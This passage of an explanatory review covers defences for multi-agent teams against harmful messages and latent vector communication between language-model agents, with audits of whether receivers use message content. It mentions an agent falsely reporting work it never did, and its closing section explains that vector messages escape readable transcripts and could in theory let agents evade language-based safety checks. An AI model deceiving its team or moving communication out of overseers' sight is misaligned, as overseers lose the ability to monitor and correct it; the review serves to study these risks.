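votes. For continuous actions, clean subsets must outnumber the rest, as they do here by 21 to 15. Each entry of the chosen action then lies within the range that the clean subsets suggest. With three bad messages, only 15 of the 36 pairs would be clean, and the guarantee for continuous actions would fail.

With AME, agents earned similar rewards with and without an attack from one or two bad senders, both in a food-collecting game with nine agents and in an inventory task with ten. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. Training agents against a learned attacker did not make them more robust. The researchers fixed the communication rules in these two tasks, but AME also worked with learned messages in a task where agents classified handwritten digits.

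The guarantee ensures only that some honest messages support the chosen action, which may not be the best one. It is most useful when honest messages contain overlapping information. If only one of nine senders can see an approaching car, its warning appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, so the other 28 can outvote it. A vote would also work very badly in the earlier game, where only one agent knew the rewarded action. Larger subsets would include the warning more often, but a smaller share of them would be free of bad messages. With two bad messages among nine, 35 of the 84 triples (42%) have neither, compared with 58% of the pairs.

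### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Ma and colleagues' method, DMAC, instead makes teams less dependent on a few links. In T2MAC, 30% of the links between agents carried nearly 70% of the communication. DMAC trains an adversary to block the links whose loss hurts the team most, while blocking as few as possible. The team then continues training with those links blocked, so it has to learn to use others. The table compares DMAC, AME and Xue and colleagues' filter, each applied to T2MAC and tested against messages trained to do harm.

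| Defence | StarCraft wins, normal | StarCraft wins, attacked | Traffic success, normal | Traffic success, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 27.8% | 91.7% | 45.8% |
| AME | 82.2% | 37.6% | 91.9% | 50.8% |
| Detection and reconstruction | 80.9% | 33.2% | 90.8% | 47.4% |
| DMAC | 83.7% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 70.4% |

DMAC recovered much more of the lost performance than the other defences, although the attacks still lowered the team's performance by over 20 points in both tasks. AME did far worse here than in the tests by Sun and colleagues. This may be because T2MAC agents choose whom to communicate with, which could leave a receiver with too few honest messages for a useful vote.

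DMAC spreads communication more evenly, which may make a team harder to interpret. Kailas and colleagues found that attention weights explained behaviour better when training concentrated them on a few links. Designers may therefore have to give up some robustness to see more clearly which messages matter.

In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed a system called Herm to make messages robust to noise and readable. Herm gives every entity, attribute and range of values its own long random vector. To report an enemy's health, for example, the sender combines the vectors for "health" and its value by a fixed mathematical operation, combines the result with the enemy's identity vector, and adds it to the rest of the message. An observer can reverse these operations and look up the closest value in a dictionary. The vectors are nearly at right angles to one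 another, so moderate noise seldom causes one value to be mistaken for another. Herm outperformed other systems under various kinds of noise.

This protects a message in transit but does not prevent a sender from encoding false information. If a self-interested agent used Herm to report that it had covered an area it never visited, the observer would decode the claim correctly but would need another agent's observations to find out that it was false.

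## Continuous messages between language-model agents

Teams of language models usually communicate in text. For example, a planner writes a plan, a critic replies, and a third model writes the answer. Some researchers now let such agents send each other internal vectors, and call this latent communication. These messages are continuous, like those of CommNet and TarMAC, and it is just as uncertain whether receivers use their content.

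One motive for sending vectors instead of text is to avoid losing information. A language model computes a hidden state, which is a vector, at each position and uses it to choose the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Beyond Tokens*, Liu (2026) estimates that one token carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can hold over 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of vectors, since a text message contains many tokens and a receiver may be unable to extract most of what a vector holds. The other motive is speed, because with text the sender must write one token at a time and the receiver must then process all of them.

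Some systems send hidden states, while others send the attention cache, in which a Transformer stores a key and a value for every token at every layer. The keys work like TarMAC's signatures, and each new token supplies the query. An agent that receives another agent's cache can attend to that agent's tokens as if it had processed them itself.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built LatentMAS. In one version, four copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. Each of the other three runs for up to 80 steps, feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input. It then passes its cache to the next agent, which places that cache in front of its own.

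*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) traces this line of work back to CommNet and other early studies of emergent communication. In both CommNet and LatentMAS, one agent's internal state enters another agent's network without first being converted into symbols. But CommNet agents must learn their code from scratch by reinforcement learning, whereas LatentMAS needs no training because copies of a pretrained model already represent things in the same way. Other language-model systems train a small connecting network, usually on correct answers instead of rewards. Language-model agents also send far larger messages than CommNet agents. A CommNet car broadcasts 50 numbers, while a cache contains keys and values for the sender's whole text.

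### Diffusion models that exchange averages

The recent channel most similar to CommNet's is the one Gazzaev and colleagues described in October 2026. Their agents are masked diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Between passes, each agent compresses its hidden states into a message of four 128-number vectors, then receives the average of the other agents' messages, as in CommNet. Supervised training updates only the networks that write and read messages, not the diffusion models.

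All three tasks used two agents, so each "average" contained a single message. The experiments therefore don't test whether the code would survive averaging in a larger team.

In the first task, the agents had to follow a chain of two to four facts divided between them. In the second, only one agent knew which of ten slots to look up, and the other had the table of codes. The third used school science questions that depend on two facts, and each agent got one. The table shows the receiver's accuracy, including the science results mentioned earlier.

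| Task | Test questions | No message | Right message | Message from another question | One late exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 2,000 | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | – |
| Code table | 1,024 | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Science questions | 1,000 | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 87.8% |

More specific substitutions also support the conclusion that the receiver uses the content. When the researchers swapped an entry in the sender's code table, the receiver gave the new code every time. When they changed one of the sender's facts in the chain task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the newly correct one in 72.9%.

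The best time to communicate depended on the task. The code-table task requires a request and then a reply, so a single exchange at the end came too late. On the science questions, one late exchange beat four earlier ones by 7.0 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.6) and used a third as much computation. Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages disturb an agent while it is still working on its own fact.

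The science results may have another explanation. During training, an extra classifier encouraged each message to preserve the label of the correct answer, so a message may contain the sender's guess at the answer more than the fact the sender was given. A guess would improve with time, and a guess taken from a question with a different answer would do a lot of harm. Swapping messages between questions that share an answer label but depend on different facts would help separate the two explanations.

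### The July 2026 audit

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS with two versions of the language model Qwen3, which have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They kept the receiver and its prompt the same and compared four settings:

- no message;
- the current-example message, which the sender produced from the problem being solved;
- an other-example message of similar length, which the sender produced from a different problem in the same test;
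- a self-generated message, which the receiver produced for itself with a matched amount of computation.

The first three of the five measures adapt positive signalling, positive listening and causal influence of communication (CIC) to continuous messages. The last two measure the effect on accuracy.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message, and whether the sender's own answer was correct |
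| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current-example message and with none |
| CIC | Its predictions with the current-example and other-example messages |
| Content-attributable gain | Its accuracy with the current-example and other-example messages |
| Self-substitution gap | Its accuracy with the current-example and self-generated messages |

If $U$ is accuracy, the overall effect of the channel splits exactly into two parts:

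$$U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{other}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect that remains when the message comes from another problem. The second is the gain due to the message's content. Zhang and Emu applied this to GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Effects are in percentage points.

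| Test | Model | Problems × runs | Overall effect | Remains with another problem's message | From the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
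| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

The channel made almost no difference to the 4B model's accuracy on GSM8K, and the receiver would have done about as well, or slightly better, with no message. Splitting this difference gives two larger effects that nearly cancel, and the 95% intervals for both exclude zero. The positive effect, +5.17 points, is a gain over a harmful message.

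On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, or nine of the 60 problems, and more than half of that gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The interval for the effect of the message's content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so this effect could be very small. For the 8B model, the interval for this effect includes zero, as do the intervals on ARC-Challenge.

Both parts of the GSM8K effect changed sign with the 8B model. Zhang and Emu take this as evidence that the channel works differently in different settings. With 60 problems and two runs, chance could also explain the sign changes.

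A message can have useful content even if the receiver could have produced something just as useful alone. On GSM8K, the 4B model's self-substitution gap was −2.00 points, with an interval that includes zero, so there is no sign that a separate sender helped. On MATH-500, the 8B model's gap was +10.00 points (2.50 to 20.00), but its content-attributable gain was only 1.88. These figures imply that a self-generated message was no better than none, while a message about an unrelated problem added 8 points. The reason is unclear, and the 10-point gap represents only four of the 40 problems.

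The prediction measures did not track accuracy. Messages improved results on MATH-500 even in runs where they barely changed the receiver's first token. These models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a CIC score based on the first token could miss most of a message's influence.

### When the receiver needs the message

Cheng and colleagues ran a larger audit of LatentMAS in August 2026, with five runs of 500 problems for each model and test. On GSM8K, the right content raised the 4B model's score by 1.52 points (90% interval 1.08 to 1.96) but made no difference to the 8B model's score (−0.98 to 0.98). The 4B model had also gained in July, by more than three times as much, while the 8B model's apparent loss in July did not recur.

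They also built a test that the receiver could not pass alone. The sender saw four made-up names, each with a made-up code word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With Qwen3-8B, the receiver was right in all 1,500 cases. When the sender's list did not contain the answer, accuracy fell to 23–25%, about chance. When the cache came from another question, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched that question's correct choice.

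LatentMAS can therefore transmit facts, and its receivers use them when they have no other source. On ordinary benchmarks, the sender and receiver see the same question, so the sender has little to pass on. Similarly, the agents in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games ignored messages because they could already see all the payoffs.

Even when a receiving model needs a message, the message's content may not help it. Cheng and colleagues applied the same test to Cache-to-Cache (C2C), which uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for another, and could not detect any benefit from the right content. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that C2C raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 15.44 points, and 0.42 points of that gain depended on receiving the right message. They think the rest comes from the trained interface, which adapts the receiver to the benchmark regardless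 of the message.

Draft-KV sends the receiver the cache that the sender builds up while drafting an answer. On a general-knowledge test, a receiver with half a billion parameters scored 78.04% with the right messages, 36.40% with mismatched ones and 37.45% alone. The receiver may mostly be copying a stronger model's answer, because the sender had 8 billion parameters and its training drafts ended with its chosen option. The scores still show that training can make a receiver depend on the content of messages.

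Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, also identified what the messages meant. Four copies of a small language model passed along two vectors of 896 numbers. The first copy saw a starting number, and each of the others saw at most one arithmetic operation, modulo 17, described in words. In six trained teams, Marincat took problems the team had solved and replaced messages with ones from other problems. If the new message came from a point with the same running total, 94 to 100% of answers stayed correct. If the total was different, the answer usually changed to the one the new total implied. The vectors therefore worked roughly as a code for the running total.

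The code was less readable when every copy could see all the operations. Only one of ten such teams learned to solve new problems well, and swapping messages with the same total worked in 12 to 25% of cases. Restricting each agent's view may therefore encourage a more readable code. But the restriction also identified each copy's own operation, and Marincat notes that this could explain the difference.

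### Interlat and its mismatched messages

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, trained a receiver to act on a sender's hidden states. In their system, Interlat, one model plans a simulated household task, and the receiver gets the last-layer hidden state from each step of that plan but no text. The table gives success rates on tasks of the kind seen in training and on unseen ones.

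| Message | 7B model, seen | 7B, unseen | 0.5B model, seen | 0.5B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for this task | 70.5% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Hidden states for another task | 61.4% | 61.9% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| Randomly rotated hidden states | 57.9% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 52.0% |
| The plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% | 54.5% | 47.3% |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

Messages from another task removed the whole benefit for the 7B model and most of it for the 0.5B model. Du and colleagues conclude that the receivers use task-specific content. This is less clear for the 0.5B model, which kept about four-fifths of its gain over no message on seen tasks when the vectors were randomly rotated, even though rotation should make them unreadable. Some information may survive because rotation doesn't change the number of vectors or the angles between them.

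The training objective also favours this result. One of its terms is

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot \mid H),\; p(\cdot \mid \tilde H)\big),$$

where $H$ is the right message, $\tilde H$ is one from another task, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising it makes the receiver respond differently to the two messages, as the listening objective of Eccles and colleagues does with messages and silence. One way to satisfy the term is to act badly on mismatched messages, which would exaggerate the drop in the table. A comparison with no message avoids this problem, and there the 7B model gained 8 points on seen tasks and 3 on unseen ones.

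### HyLaT's mixture of text and vectors

*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of the conversation readable. In each turn, an agent produces six vectors, which are meant to replace a written explanation, and then a short text, such as its current answer. During training, the researchers run the model once with a written explanation and once with vectors. They adjust the model so that its internal state just before the answer in the vector run moves closer to its state at the same point in the written run.

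In two-round debates between three agents with 1 billion parameters each, HyLaT agents averaged 57.8% accuracy, using 72 tokens and 1.5 seconds per question. Agents trained on the same data to write everything out averaged 58.4%, using 505 tokens and 5.5 seconds. Agents that exchanged only vectors until the last round took 0.7 seconds but averaged 56.2% accuracy.

Mou and colleagues then examined the attention weights in an example debate. When an agent began generating its second-round vectors, it attended mainly to the other agent's first-round vectors. They call this "suggestive evidence" of an exchange and caution that attention patterns are not causal explanations. That caution is justified, because Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT that a heavily weighted vector can contribute little.

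HyLaT's accuracy also remained stable when the researchers added moderate noise to the vectors. They attribute this to the text carrying the critical information, but the result is equally consistent with agents making little use of their partners' vectors. Replacing those vectors with ones from another debate, while leaving the text unchanged, would show how much the agents communicate through the vectors.

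### What a text log leaves out

When agents communicate only in text, people can check their work by reading the transcript. If the agents also exchange vectors, the transcript no longer contains everything they tell each other. A HyLaT transcript might show that an agent switched from answer A to answer B after hearing from a partner, but not the partner's reasons. Operators can store the vectors, but they would need probes or substitution tests to interpret them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that exchanging vectors makes monitoring and debugging harder, and that agents could in theory use the vectors to get around safety measures that check language.

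Messages sent as vectors can spread mistakes, as text messages do. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents answer medical exam questions alone and then reconsider after a message from another agent. When the receiver had been right and the sender wrong, the receiver kept the right answer 98% of the time if it reconsidered without a message, 42% after reading the sender's full reasoning, and 33% after receiving a cache through a method adapted from LatentMAS. A reviewer could look for the error in the written reasoning but could not read the cache.

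The main argument for sending vectors instead of text is efficiency. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS used 70.8 to 83.7% fewer output tokens than the same kind of team communicating in text, and ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast. Interlat cut the time to produce a message from 9.19 seconds to 0.39 by sending only eight vectors, and to 0.20 with a sender trained to compress. But on unseen tasks, receivers of these short messages succeeded 57.5% and 60.5% of the time, no better than the 62.2% without communication.

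The saving also depends on where the agents run. According to Liu, sending vectors is faster only if the text processing it avoids would take longer than setting up the transfer, converting the vectors, moving them across the link and inserting them into the receiver. A 500-megabyte cache takes half a second to cross a link that carries one gigabyte per second, which could cancel the gain from skipping a short text.

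Liu recommends that agents use text when people need to review their messages, and vectors for intermediate steps. As an alternative, he recommends sending a short readable statement with the vectors. He wants the two cryptographically bound, because checks on text alone can miss tampering with a cache. The binding would show that nobody had altered the vectors in transit, but a reviewer would still need to test whether the vectors agreed with the statement.
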